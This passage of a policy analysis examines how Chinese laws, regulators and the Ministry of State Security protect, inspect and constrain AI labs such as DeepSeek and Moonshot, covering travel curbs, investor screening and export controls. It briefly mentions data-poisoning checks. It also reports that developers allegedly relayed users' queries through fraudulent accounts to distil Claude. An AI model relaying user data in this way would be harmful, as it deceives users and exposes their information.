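Under the Cybersecurity Law, a lab may have to give the state technical help as well as data. The legislature passed the law in 2016, and the current version took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 30 requires "network operators" to give technical support and assistance to police and state security organs that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Network operators include anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, which would include any AI developer.

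The law does not define support or assistance. Engineers might have to help officers search chat logs, for example, or explain how a system stores its records. Article 30 does not mention weights and is a weak basis for demanding them. It would be more useful after a bureau had obtained the weights under the Data Security Law, because a large model is hard to run without people who know it. The bureau could then use Article 30 to make the engineers help set it up.

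The Cybersecurity Law also offers protection, most of it for operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure or leakage could seriously endanger national security or the public. These operators must, at their own expense, run background checks on staff in key positions and test their security every year. In return, Article 41 directs the CAC and other departments to organise emergency drills, share security information and help restore systems after an incident. Other companies may join the protection scheme voluntarily. An analyst would need to know whether a particular lab takes part before assuming that any of this applies to it.

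Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law requires companies that find a security flaw in their products to fix it, tell users and report it to the authorities. A 2021 rule gives them 48 hours to report software vulnerabilities to the industry ministry. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has traced how such reports reach the MSS.

A vulnerability report does not include model weights, but it could help someone steal them. If the flaw is in software a lab uses to serve its models, anyone who learns of it before the lab fixes it has a possible way in. However, the MSS has easier ways of getting data from a Chinese lab, so the reports are probably more useful to it for breaking into foreign organisations that use the same software. This gives a foreign customer of a Chinese developer reason for concern even if the developer never hands over customer data.

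Article 32 ought to limit this use. The CAC and other departments may use information they obtain in their cybersecurity work only to safeguard cybersecurity, which the law defines as keeping networks stable and their data safe. Breaking into someone else's network does not fit that definition. But the specific penalty for misuse is disciplinary action against the officials responsible, and a lab would have to rely on other officials to impose it. The same limit, with the same weakness, should apply when the CAC considers passing a lab's information to the MSS for intelligence work.

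The CAC's checks on chatbots deal more directly with the models. Companies file generative AI services with the regulator and undergo testing before releasing them to the public. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses in AI, and unfiled models were one of its first targets. By July the campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to Yicai's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a Chinese business news item based on the regulator's announcement. That total covers every kind of violation, not only unfiled models.

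The announcement gives some idea of what inspectors look for. The CAC's office in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, examined how well models screened content, whether their training data was safe, and how companies guarded against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. In Guangdong, officials combined automated checks with visits and meetings with companies. DeepSeek built tools into its data collection to detect malicious samples. These tools make its models safer from sabotage, but the company pays for them itself.

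None of these checks requires a copy of the weights. An inspector can test a content filter by asking the chatbot forbidden questions, as any user could. Filing and testing therefore do not show that the CAC holds a company's models. Inspectors can more easily learn about training methods, and studying how a lab chose and cleaned its training data may reveal commercially valuable information. Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets they learn this way.

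### The CAC's investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the CAC reportedly intervened to protect data from AI developers. The case began on 10 September, when the American company Anthropic published a threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), accusing seven Chinese developers of illicitly distilling its Claude models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic had not given permission and does not offer Claude in China. It alleged that the developers had reached Claude through resellers who opened thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards.

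Anthropic alleged that some developers had also forwarded their users' questions to Claude, without telling the users, so that they could train on the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives the example of Moonshot, maker of the Kimi chatbot. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's own. Some of the relayed questions contained sensitive user data, which, according to Ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026), an Israeli news report, included information connected with military sites. On this account, people who thought they were using a Chinese service had been sending their text to an American company.

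Stan (2026) calculated in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Anthropic's figures came to roughly 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of them between May and July, and Moonshot for about 23 million over the same months. DeepSeek made more than 12.1 million in 14 days in July. Zhipu made 3.4 million and Xiaomi just over 400,000. The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime.

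On 22 September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating the two companies, citing people with knowledge of the matter. One of the article's reporters wrote that the regulator had summoned all seven developers but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a Russian state media account of the Western reporting, said that CAC staff visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was. The government reportedly feared that the companies had exposed sensitive military, police and business data to the United States and broken Chinese data rules.

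Neither company had commented publicly when Stan wrote, and the CAC had not decided on a penalty. No outcome was public by early December 2026.

The evidence for the investigation therefore comes mainly from unnamed sources. Stan had not independently verified the story, and Sputnik was also repeating Western coverage, so the number of outlets that carried it adds little confirmation. The allegation of a leak comes instead from Anthropic, which could see the traffic reaching its own systems. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and had an interest in making their conduct look bad.

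If the reports are right, the CAC's choice of targets suggests that it cared more about what Chinese users' questions had revealed to Anthropic than about Chinese companies copying an American model. Alibaba accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, so a regulator mainly concerned about copying would have had most reason to start there, but Alibaba was not the focus. The Chinese foreign ministry had meanwhile defended the industry in public. On 9 September, after US agencies accused several Chinese developers of distillation, its spokeswoman attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and told Washington to stop smearing the country.

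The CAC had plausible legal grounds for acting. Both the Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law let regulators summon companies over significant security risks and order changes. The Cybersecurity Law also forbids companies to give personal information to others without consent unless they have anonymized it. The rules on sending important data abroad could also apply if users had typed in such data. The ban in Article 36 would be harder to use, because Anthropic is a company and not a foreign court or police force. Still, Anthropic acknowledges sharing intelligence from its investigations with authorities where appropriate, so the fear that some information might reach the US government had some basis.

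The case is evidence that a Chinese regulator may protect user data when the developer has a reason to give it away. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly gained training material from the arrangement while their users bore the risk. More spending on defences against hackers would not have changed that, but the threat of punishment might. Other Chinese AI companies began auditing their own practices after the investigation, according to the French technology news site Clubic's *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (2026). That effect should count as protection for user data, though it does little to protect the companies' weights or methods.

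The case is weaker evidence of the state's ability to detect leaks. The reported investigation followed a publication by the American company that had received the data, and by then Moonshot's alleged campaign had run from May to July. The MSS had warned developers in June about platforms that relay requests to foreign models, but DeepSeek's alleged campaign came a month later. Either the warning did not reach the right people or the companies thought the training data was worth the risk.

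The investigation also gave the CAC a reason to inspect the companies. To judge how much military or police information had leaked, its staff would need to know what users had typed, and the easiest way to find out would be to read their conversations. None of the reports alleges that the regulator copied chat logs, took weights or shared anything with the MSS. But if a user wanted to keep a conversation from both governments, it could have been exposed when the developer forwarded it to Anthropic and again when the CAC investigated.

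## What counterintelligence protection the Ministry of State Security supplies

China's Counter-Espionage Law puts the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and its local bureaus in charge of keeping foreign spies from taking a developer's secrets. They have legal authority to help an AI lab in many ways, from training its staff to ordering an internet provider to block an attack. There is almost no public evidence that they have done so for any particular lab, but counterintelligence agencies everywhere keep such work secret, so the lack of evidence does not mean they have not.

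| What the MSS can do for a lab | Legal basis | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Designate it a key unit with stricter precautions | 2021 rules, Article 9; 2023 law, Articles 17–20 | Written in law; no AI developer publicly named |
| Give advice, warnings and staff training | 2021 rules, Articles 11–12 | Shown for warnings to developers in general; effect unknown |
| Inspect its premises and test its networks | 2021 rules, Articles 21–24; 2023 law, Article 22 | Written in law |
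| Investigate a suspected spy on its staff | 2023 law, Articles 24–37 | Written in law; no public case names an AI developer |
| Have a cyberattack blocked | 2023 law, Article 36 | Stated by officials for a state body, not for an AI developer |
| Help it obtain advanced chips | None in these two texts | Reported by unnamed officials; helps with supply, not security |

### The 2021 rules and the 2023 law

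The MSS issued its rules on counter-espionage precautions in April 2021. Northwestern Polytechnical University's *Ministry of State Security Announces Order No. 1 of 2021* (2021) gives an English text. China Daily quoted a ministry official as saying at the time that some core areas of the country had weak precautions and lacked accountability. Two years later the legislature put the rules' system of key units and technical tests into a revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect in July 2023.

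Under the 2021 rules, each organisation has the main responsibility for protecting itself. Every company must train its staff, take precautions, report suspected spying promptly and assist state security officers who are carrying out lawful duties. The MSS advises companies and checks their work. Labs therefore pay for most of the security work that the state requires of them. Local governments may pay for some of the rest. In a 2021 regulation, Shaanxi's provincial legislature required governments at county level and above to fund precaution work, but that duty does not obviously cover a private company's costs. Shanghai, Chongqing and Zhejiang also have local rules, according to Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know about China's Counter-Espionage Law*, so a lab's position may depend on its location.

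The MSS's powers help a lab most if stealing from it counts as espionage. In China Daily's English text, the 2023 law's definition of espionage includes stealing data "related to national security or interests" for someone abroad. A leading model's unreleased weights would probably qualify. The clause on hacking is narrower and covers only attacks by spy agencies or their collaborators against state bodies, organisations that handle secrets, and key information infrastructure. An ordinary AI lab may be none of these. If a foreign intelligence agency hacked such a lab, the MSS could still rely on a general clause about activities that endanger national security.

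### What designation would require of a lab

The strictest precautions apply to "key units", the organisations that the MSS considers most vulnerable to spying. If it designated an AI lab, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The MSS and other relevant departments decide whether the lab belongs on the list. They look at its type, industry, level of secrecy and foreign contacts, and at whether it has had security incidents before.
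2. The MSS informs the lab in writing.
3. The lab sets up a counter-espionage system and makes particular departments and employees responsible for it.
4. It vets people before they start in classified posts and has them sign security commitments. They and colleagues who deal with foreigners get regular training and must report matters that affect national security.
5. The lab makes plans for its foreign exchanges, briefs employees before trips abroad and interviews them when they return.
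6. It isolates or reinforces sensitive premises and installs equipment that meets the state's anti-espionage standards.
7. It inspects itself regularly and fixes what it finds. It also checks that people who have left sensitive posts keep to their obligations for a set period.

A lab that carried out all these steps well would be harder to infiltrate, though it would pay for nearly all of them itself. Several resemble RAND's measures against insiders and foreign agencies. The vetting in step 4 may miss the people who matter most, because it applies to staff who handle classified matters, which normally means state secrets. A commercial lab's training methods are not automatically state secrets, so the lab could satisfy the rules without vetting most of the researchers who know those methods.

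The penalties for weak precautions are mild. The MSS can set a deadline for improvements, and its officers must check them within 15 working days of receiving the company's report. If the company still falls short, they can call in its managers. If harm results, the 2023 law also allows them to issue a warning or circulate a notice of criticism. Neither text sets a fine for poor precautions alone.

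No AI developer is publicly known to be a key unit. The rules require the MSS to notify the units on its list but don't require it to tell the public, and the ministry was still drawing up the list when CGTN (2021), a Chinese state broadcaster, covered the rules. In *China opens new front in national fight against spy threats*, Mai expected the list to include government bodies, defence contractors and social groups. Global Times' *China adopts new anti-espionage regulation* (2021) described it more broadly, as covering companies and organisations susceptible to foreign infiltration. That description could easily fit an AI lab with foreign customers and a valuable unreleased model, but an analyst cannot tell whether DeepSeek or Alibaba takes a key unit's precautions.

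### Investigating a suspected spy

The MSS can probably add most to a lab's own security when a foreign agency tries to recruit someone inside. Suppose a lab suspects that an engineer is selling its training methods to a foreign intelligence service. The lab can check its access logs, question the engineer and dismiss them, but it can't search their home, examine their bank accounts or tap their phone, as the MSS can.

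With the right approval, the 2023 law lets state security officers search people and premises, look into a suspect's property, freeze assets they suspect are being used for espionage, and stop a suspect from leaving the country. After "strict approval formalities" they may also use technical investigative measures, which can include electronic surveillance. The law also gives some recruits a reason to confess, because someone whom a foreign spy organisation coerced or tricked into joining it abroad, and who then worked against China, may escape punishment by coming forward promptly and showing repentance. A lab can offer to keep such a person on, but it cannot promise them immunity from prosecution.

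The lab has mixed incentives about calling the officers in. It must report suspected espionage, and the MSS can order improvements if the lab reports late or conceals something. But the 2021 rules also allow such an order simply because a spy case has occurred, so a lab that reports one may draw scrutiny to its own failings. Once an investigation begins, the lab must answer questions truthfully and hand over relevant information. A manager who wanted to keep a security problem quiet might therefore let the engineer resign.

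### What officers see during an inspection

The MSS can inspect any company, not only a key unit, if it finds a risk, receives a tip or has another counter-espionage need. A company can also apply for an inspection. The head of a state security bureau at city level or above must approve the inspection. Officers may then question staff, read documents, walk through the premises and examine communications equipment. If they see a risk, they may connect specialised testing equipment to the company's networks or test them remotely. Before a remote test, they tell the company when it will happen and what it will cover.

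An inspection like this could be very useful to a lab because a state security bureau may recognise hacking tools that a foreign intelligence agency has used against other Chinese targets. The lab may have no other way to learn this. The bureau can also share its risk assessments and recommend improvements. If a bureau did this regularly for a lab, a comparison based only on security budgets would understate how well protected the lab was.

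Officers would also learn from the inspection how to get into the lab's systems. To judge whether an intruder could reach the weights of an unreleased model, they would need to know which servers hold the weights, who can log in and which connections are poorly secured. The rules require them to record what they find. The MSS already receives reports of software flaws, and an inspection could show it which of those flaws a particular lab had not fixed. Officers can also order the lab to isolate, remove or stop using equipment.

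The Counter-Espionage Law limits what state security organs may do with the information they obtain more clearly than the National Intelligence Law does. They may use information from counter-espionage work only for counter-espionage, must keep trade secrets confidential, and may obtain only the data an assignment requires. A bureau that came across a developer's model weights during an inspection therefore could not lawfully give them to its analysts as a general-purpose tool. The law also names the bodies that hear complaints, including prosecutors and the next level up in the state security system. According to China Daily, the later articles allow a company to challenge a penalty through administrative review and then in court.

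These limits depend on someone noticing a breach, and a lab has no obvious way to learn what happens to inspection records after the officers leave. The same ministry runs foreign intelligence, so it could use the records for that purpose without transferring them to another agency. Officers who wanted the weights for a different purpose could also return with a request under the Data Security Law. A lab that refuses them data in a counter-espionage case faces the penalties in the Data Security Law, while obstructing an assignment can bring up to ten days' detention and a fine of 30,000 yuan. Still, no public case shows the MSS copying a model during an inspection.

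### What the ministry has said about AI

In June 2026, the MSS posted a warning on its WeChat account about relay services for foreign models. According to Jiang, the ministry said some operators had weak security controls and stored users' data on their servers without adequate encryption, so the data could leak or be sold. The ministry advised developers to choose authorised platforms and take precautions with user data.

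This advice was useful because a programmer who asks a foreign model to fix code may paste in part of an employer's training software, and the relay operator could then keep a copy. A lab could reduce that risk by controlling which services its staff use. But the notice was general guidance that anyone could read, and nothing public shows how many developers followed it. The notice also served the ministry's interest in keeping Chinese data away from American companies.

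Chen Yixin's September 2026 article shows more about the ministry's priorities. According to Martin, Chen listed five risks after the political ones: more powerful hacking; espionage and data leaks; foreign technology controls and monopolies; algorithmic decision-making in running society; and AI's effect on warfare.

Chen's remarks on espionage come closest to a lab's concerns. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his warning that foreign agencies use web crawlers, data mining and profiling to collect key national data, trade secrets and citizens' private information. He also complained that some Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign AI products. Both remarks concern what spies could learn with the help of AI. Neither Martin nor China Daily reports him warning that foreign agencies might steal Chinese models. The article is therefore weak evidence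 that the ministry makes guarding model weights a priority, though a minister might have good reasons not to discuss that in public.

Chen called for stronger security reviews and for an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. Such a platform might notice the same attacker probing several labs, a pattern no single lab could see. It would probably need information from the labs' own systems to do that, and it could give officers permanent access to those systems, where an inspection gives them access only once. China Daily does not specify who would run the platform or what it would collect. The platform is still only a stated plan of the ministry, so it does not yet protect any lab.

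### Help with obtaining chips

On 21 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the MSS had spent at least two years helping Chinese companies get around Western export restrictions on advanced chips. According to *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (The Hitavada, 2026), an Indian newspaper's summary of the story, a working group under Chen helps companies acquire chips and smuggle them into China, and gathers intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains. The group reports directly to Chen, according to *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same story.

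The newspaper's sources were serving and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. They may know a good deal about the MSS, but the American officials have served a government that is trying to keep these chips out of China. The many outlets that repeated the story did not independently confirm it.

Chen's public statements support the account of the ministry's aim, but the claims about the working group and smuggling come from unnamed officials. 陳 reported that in April 2026 Chen called in a Communist Party journal for a deeper "anti-blockade" struggle to master key technologies that China cannot buy or get by asking. He has also said more than once that fighting Western limits on technology is an important part of his ministry's work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026).

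China's published denials concern a related allegation by US officials that a Chinese businesswoman worked with Chinese intelligence to spy on Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed a report on the matter as "groundless speculation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He repeated the denial on 9 November, according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). The Hitavada also quotes China calling the allegations "pure fabrication". Guo made both statements before the *New York Times* published its account of the working group, so neither is a denial of the chip campaign.

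Even if the account is entirely correct, the campaign only helps labs obtain chips, which let them train larger models but don't make those models harder for a foreign agency to steal. The group's knowledge of supply chains might help a lab detect tampered hardware, but none of these accounts describes the group providing such help. An estimate of state-supplied protection should therefore exclude the campaign.

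The campaign could still give the state more access to AI labs. A lab that relied on the MSS for chips would find it hard to refuse a request for its weights, because the ministry could stop helping. The ministry would also know about purchases that might expose the lab to American sanctions. The lab might not realise that the ministry was helping it. Alex Joske, an analyst at the consultancy Garnaut Global, told the *New York Times* that the MSS is willing to use people as sources without telling them they are working for it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYT* (2026).

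How much this matters depends on facts that are not public. None of these accounts names an AI developer that got chips through the working group. A lab with other suppliers would have less to lose by refusing a request, and the ministry would set back its own campaign if it cut off a leading Chinese developer's chip supply.

### The attack and the leak at DeepSeek

The Counter-Espionage Law also gives the MSS a role in defending against cyberattacks. When a state security organ discovers the risk of an attack, it notifies the responsible departments, which may order telecoms and internet companies to fix flaws, block traffic or suspend services. In an emergency that threatens serious harm to national security, the organ can give some of these orders directly. A lab cannot give its internet provider such orders, so using this power on a lab's behalf would clearly count as state-supplied protection.

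The ministry says it gave similar help to the National Time Service Center, the state body that keeps China's standard time. In October 2025 it accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre and said its officers had helped cut off the attack. By the ministry's account, the operation began in 2022, long before anyone stopped it.

Two events at DeepSeek in January 2025 are a more direct test of the ministry's protection, because they involved an AI developer and outsiders could observe them. On 27 January, after its chatbot suddenly became popular worldwide, DeepSeek limited new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, said it had seen attackers flooding DeepSeek with traffic since early that month. The founder of 360, another Chinese security company, publicly offered his company's support.

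Chinese security companies were ready to help a developer that had become a source of national pride, but this is poor evidence of protection by the MSS. Observing an attack and offering help are different from stopping it, and both companies stood to gain publicity. QiAnXin's main shareholders include a state-owned electronics group, which blurs the line between company and state but does not show that the ministry requested or paid for its help. Traffic floods also aim to knock a service offline, so surviving one is little evidence of whether a developer could stop an intelligence agency from quietly copying its weights.

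Two days later, Wiz, an American cloud security company, announced that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. Wiz's researchers said they had found it within minutes of starting to look. DeepSeek closed the database quickly after they reported it, but anyone else who found it before then could have copied the contents.

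This was a failure of ordinary company security. Requiring a password would have prevented it at almost no cost. Without one, a foreign intelligence agency could have read the chats without recruiting an insider. The remote tests in the 2021 rules are well suited to finding such a mistake, but state protection had not made up for the company's error, perhaps because no bureau had tested DeepSeek, a test had missed the database, or DeepSeek had set it up after a test.

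The leak is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's position today. Wiz did not report finding model weights in the database, and in January 2025 DeepSeek was a small company that had just become famous. The authorities have had good reason to pay it more attention since then, and within months they had reportedly restricted some of its employees' travel.

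## How controls on staff, investors and exports guard AI technology

A foreign company can obtain a Chinese lab's technology without stealing it, by hiring the lab's researchers, buying the lab or licensing its models. Since early 2025 Chinese authorities have restricted each of these routes, and the travel limits at DeepSeek were among the first to become public. Trade and planning agencies run several of the controls. Reporters have not established who runs the travel limits, so an analyst cannot attribute them to the MSS.

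| Control | Route of loss | Agency | Evidence | Main cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid US travel, early 2025 | Leaks, recruitment or detention abroad | Unnamed authorities | Press report | Fewer foreign contacts |
| Passports held at DeepSeek, early 2025 | Staff leaving with what they know | Unclear, possibly DeepSeek itself | Unnamed insiders | Harder to attract and keep staff |
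| Approval for foreign trips, 2026 | Staff leaving with what they know | Unnamed agencies | Unnamed sources | Harder to attract and keep staff |
| Exit bans for breaking technology export rules, September 2026 | Individuals passing technology abroad | State Council | Published regulation | Legal risk for staff |
| Screening of DeepSeek's investors, early 2025 | Investors learning secrets or gaining control | Zhejiang officials | Press report | Less choice of investors |
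| Clearance for US capital, April 2026 | American shareholders gaining influence | NDRC and others | Press report that names no source | Less capital, or slower funding |
| Order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, April 2026 | Sale of the whole company | NDRC | Public order | Loss of a $2 billion sale |
| Rules on overseas deals, June 2026 | Technology leaving through investments | Not specified in press reports | Rules issued | Fewer buyers and partners |
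| Export registration and draft controls, October 2026 | Transfer of models and methods | Commerce and science ministries | Registration in force; controls still a draft | Paperwork and some lost exports |
| Offence of leaking or stealing AI technology, discussed in mid-2026 | Leaks and theft by insiders | Commerce ministry led the talks | One unnamed source; no sign of adoption | None so far |

### Limits on travel

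In early March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had begun warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travelling to the United States, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. Officials feared that travellers might leak sensitive information, that American companies might acquire valuable technology, or that the US authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. They told executives to visit the United States and its allies only when absolutely necessary, but did not ban travel.

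Insiders described a stricter arrangement at DeepSeek, where employees who worked on AI models had to hand in their passports. The Decoder could not establish whether the company or the state had ordered this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. The policy counts as state-supplied protection if officials ordered it, and as lab-funded security if DeepSeek chose it, though it cost the company almost nothing.

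Some later accounts put these events in the wrong year. In May 2026, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dated the DeepSeek measures to "earlier this year", but also placed them shortly after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out in January 2025. An analyst who relied on the wrong date would think the wider controls followed within weeks, when they came more than a year later.

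Those wider controls became public on 26 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun to restrict travel by people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anyone whom officials considered strategically important needed approval from "relevant authorities" before going abroad. China had held the passports of academics, public employees and state company executives for years, according to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026). The focus on AI and the extension to private companies were new.

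In September officials extended the requirement to some families. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a second Bloomberg report, spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for a short trip. They can still get permission, and it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of everyone on the list. The rule could make defection much harder, because a researcher who was allowed to attend a conference and did not return might have to leave their children behind.

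Nobody has reliably reported how many people need approval. The Next Web put the number at several thousand researchers without giving a source. Those who need approval include founders, researchers and executives, but Nusca noted that it was unclear whether officials chose people by seniority or by role. Bloomberg's sources said the list would grow. Both of its reports rely on unnamed people, and the outlets that repeated the reports had no separate evidence.

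A related regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 15 September 2026. Under it, citizens who break the rules on importing or exporting technology may be barred from leaving China if the violation endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Those who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return.

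The regulation is much firmer evidence than the press reports, but it does not confirm them. It applies to people who have broken a rule, while the approval system reportedly applies to researchers who have done nothing wrong. The CAC likewise assured the public that the regulation was aimed at illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). He thinks outsiders will learn how far the regulation reaches only once there are cases.

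### Whether travel limits make a lab safer

An American intelligence agency that wanted to learn Alibaba's training methods from one of its senior researchers could approach them at a conference in a third country. If the researcher can't travel without permission, the agency must either send someone into China, where the MSS may catch them, or make contact online and risk leaving traces. The restriction also makes it harder for the researcher to take a job in California and bring the methods along. Travel limits therefore address human intelligence, the threat to training methods that most worried the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

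The same agency might instead break into Alibaba's network from abroad, and travel limits would not stop it. They would also do little to stop a researcher who had already agreed to help, since that person could send files from home. The limits probably protect methods, which people carry in their heads, better than they protect weights, which a thief has to copy from a machine.

The controls may also drive away people Chinese labs need. Specialists with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's September report. Talented graduates have an incentive to leave before they become important enough to restrict. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than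 sticks" for keeping talent, as Nusca reported.

Nobody has yet shown that this is happening, or that the limits have kept people in China who would otherwise have left. The Next Web cites an 89% fall since 2017 in the migration of AI talent to the United States. Most of that period came before the first reported limits on private AI companies, so the fall is not evidence that the limits work. If few researchers were going to leave anyway, the limits prevent fewer losses than they seem to. They still affect everyone who wants to attend a conference or work with a foreign colleague.

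An employee who resents the limits might also be easier for a foreign agency to recruit. The MSS would have a better chance of catching such a person inside China, so the limits could make the lab either more or less secure overall.

Officials could also withhold travel permission to put pressure on lab staff. A lab director whose family needs approval to go on holiday has another reason to cooperate when a state security officer asks for access to a model. None of the reports alleges that officials have done this, but the same travel limits that make foreign theft harder could also make state access easier.

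### Investors and buyers

Founders explain their technology to potential funders, so an investor can learn a lot about a lab before buying any shares. In early 2025, officials in Zhejiang began screening potential investors before letting them meet the management of DeepSeek's parent company, according to The Decoder. The officials appeared to want to prevent leaks and unauthorised acquisitions. Vetting investors is one of RAND's SL4 measures, and here the province did part of the work that a Western lab would pay for itself.

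Officials may also have been better placed to screen investors. A lab can check an investor's public record, but it can't ask an intelligence service whether a fund has links to a foreign government. No public account describes what the Zhejiang officials checked or whether they turned anyone away. The screening probably did DeepSeek little harm at the time, because its parent was a hedge fund with its own money. The delay would have done more harm to a start-up that depended on outside capital.

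The restrictions on investment later spread to other companies. The Next Web reported, without naming a source, that in late April 2026 the NDRC and several other agencies told leading AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, to turn down American capital in their next funding rounds unless they had clearance. An American shareholder might use a board seat to see technical plans or press for a sale, which the guidance would prevent. It would not stop non-American shareholders from passing information to Washington.

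The best-documented control on ownership is the NDRC's order to undo Meta's roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus. The government also stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to Nusca. Since the company was already in Singapore and the buyer was American, the order probably got much of its force from the government's control over the founders.

The order shows that moving a company's headquarters abroad may not take it out of the Chinese state's reach. In 2026 investigators also looked into whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad broke export control laws, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. In early June the authorities issued rules tightening control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology and data. Meanwhile, Moonshot and several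 other start-ups were considering moving their legal home back to mainland China, The Next Web reported.

Manus is a poor example of protection against theft, however, because its owners had agreed to sell. The order benefited the state by keeping Chinese technology out of American hands, but the founders and investors lost the sale. It also came late. If Meta's engineers had studied Manus's code before April, they would still have that knowledge after the purchase was cancelled.

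Cancelling a sale, as the Manus order did, lowers the risk of theft only indirectly, because the company stays under Chinese law and keeps whatever help the MSS offers. But founders who can't sell to the highest bidder or raise money from American funds may have less to spend on their own security, so the order shouldn't be counted as protection for the company.

### Models and methods

In mid-2026 the commerce ministry discussed much stricter controls than it has since proposed. Over about a month, it led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, three people told Reuters. NDRC officials also attended. The talks covered both closed and more open models, including some not yet released. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether or when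 they would take effect.

Some of the ideas are less well sourced. Only one source told Reuters that officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. The same person was the only source for possible new limits on who may fund AI start-ups. A separate report, summarised in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, cited two people involved in the discussions. It said the ministry had asked companies about limiting the transfer of important training data abroad and about how to keep Western buyers from acquiring leading start-ups.

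There was no sign by early December 2026 that the government had adopted the leak offence. If it did, the offence would add most where no foreign spy was involved, since the Counter-Espionage Law can already cover theft for someone abroad. An engineer who took training code to a Chinese competitor, or posted it online by mistake, is harder to treat as a spy. The threat of a national security charge might deter deliberate leaks, but probably not accidental ones, and it could discourage labs from reporting accidents.

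Graham Webster, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, argued in August in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had called for encouraging "open source and openness", which many foreign observers took as a firm commitment to open-weight models. Webster noted that Xi's next point was about risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese policy documents routinely pair development with security, so neither phrase shows what the government will do when the two conflict.

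Webster found better evidence in what officials had allowed. They could have used legal or other means to stop DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot from publishing their latest weights but had not, so they must have considered the risks acceptable. Open models win foreign users, attract business for Chinese cloud companies and put pressure on the high prices of American rivals. Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would end this tolerance, since the state already watches the internet closely, but thought that the danger of cyberattacks might. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego similarly told the *South China Morning Post* (Shen 2026) that China might find open models too dangerous to release as their hacking and biological risks approached those of Anthropic's Mythos.

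Two months later, on 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. CSET explains that companies may not export banned technologies under any circumstances, while restricted ones are subject to a separate review.

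The proposed bans are narrow. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they cover the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. They also cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code. A general-purpose chatbot trained mainly on public text would not obviously fall under these bans.

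For other models, what matters is whether restricted technology itself leaves China. The ministry explained the distinction in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), its published answers to reporters:

| What a lab does with a model containing restricted technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other companies' software) | Outside the export controls |
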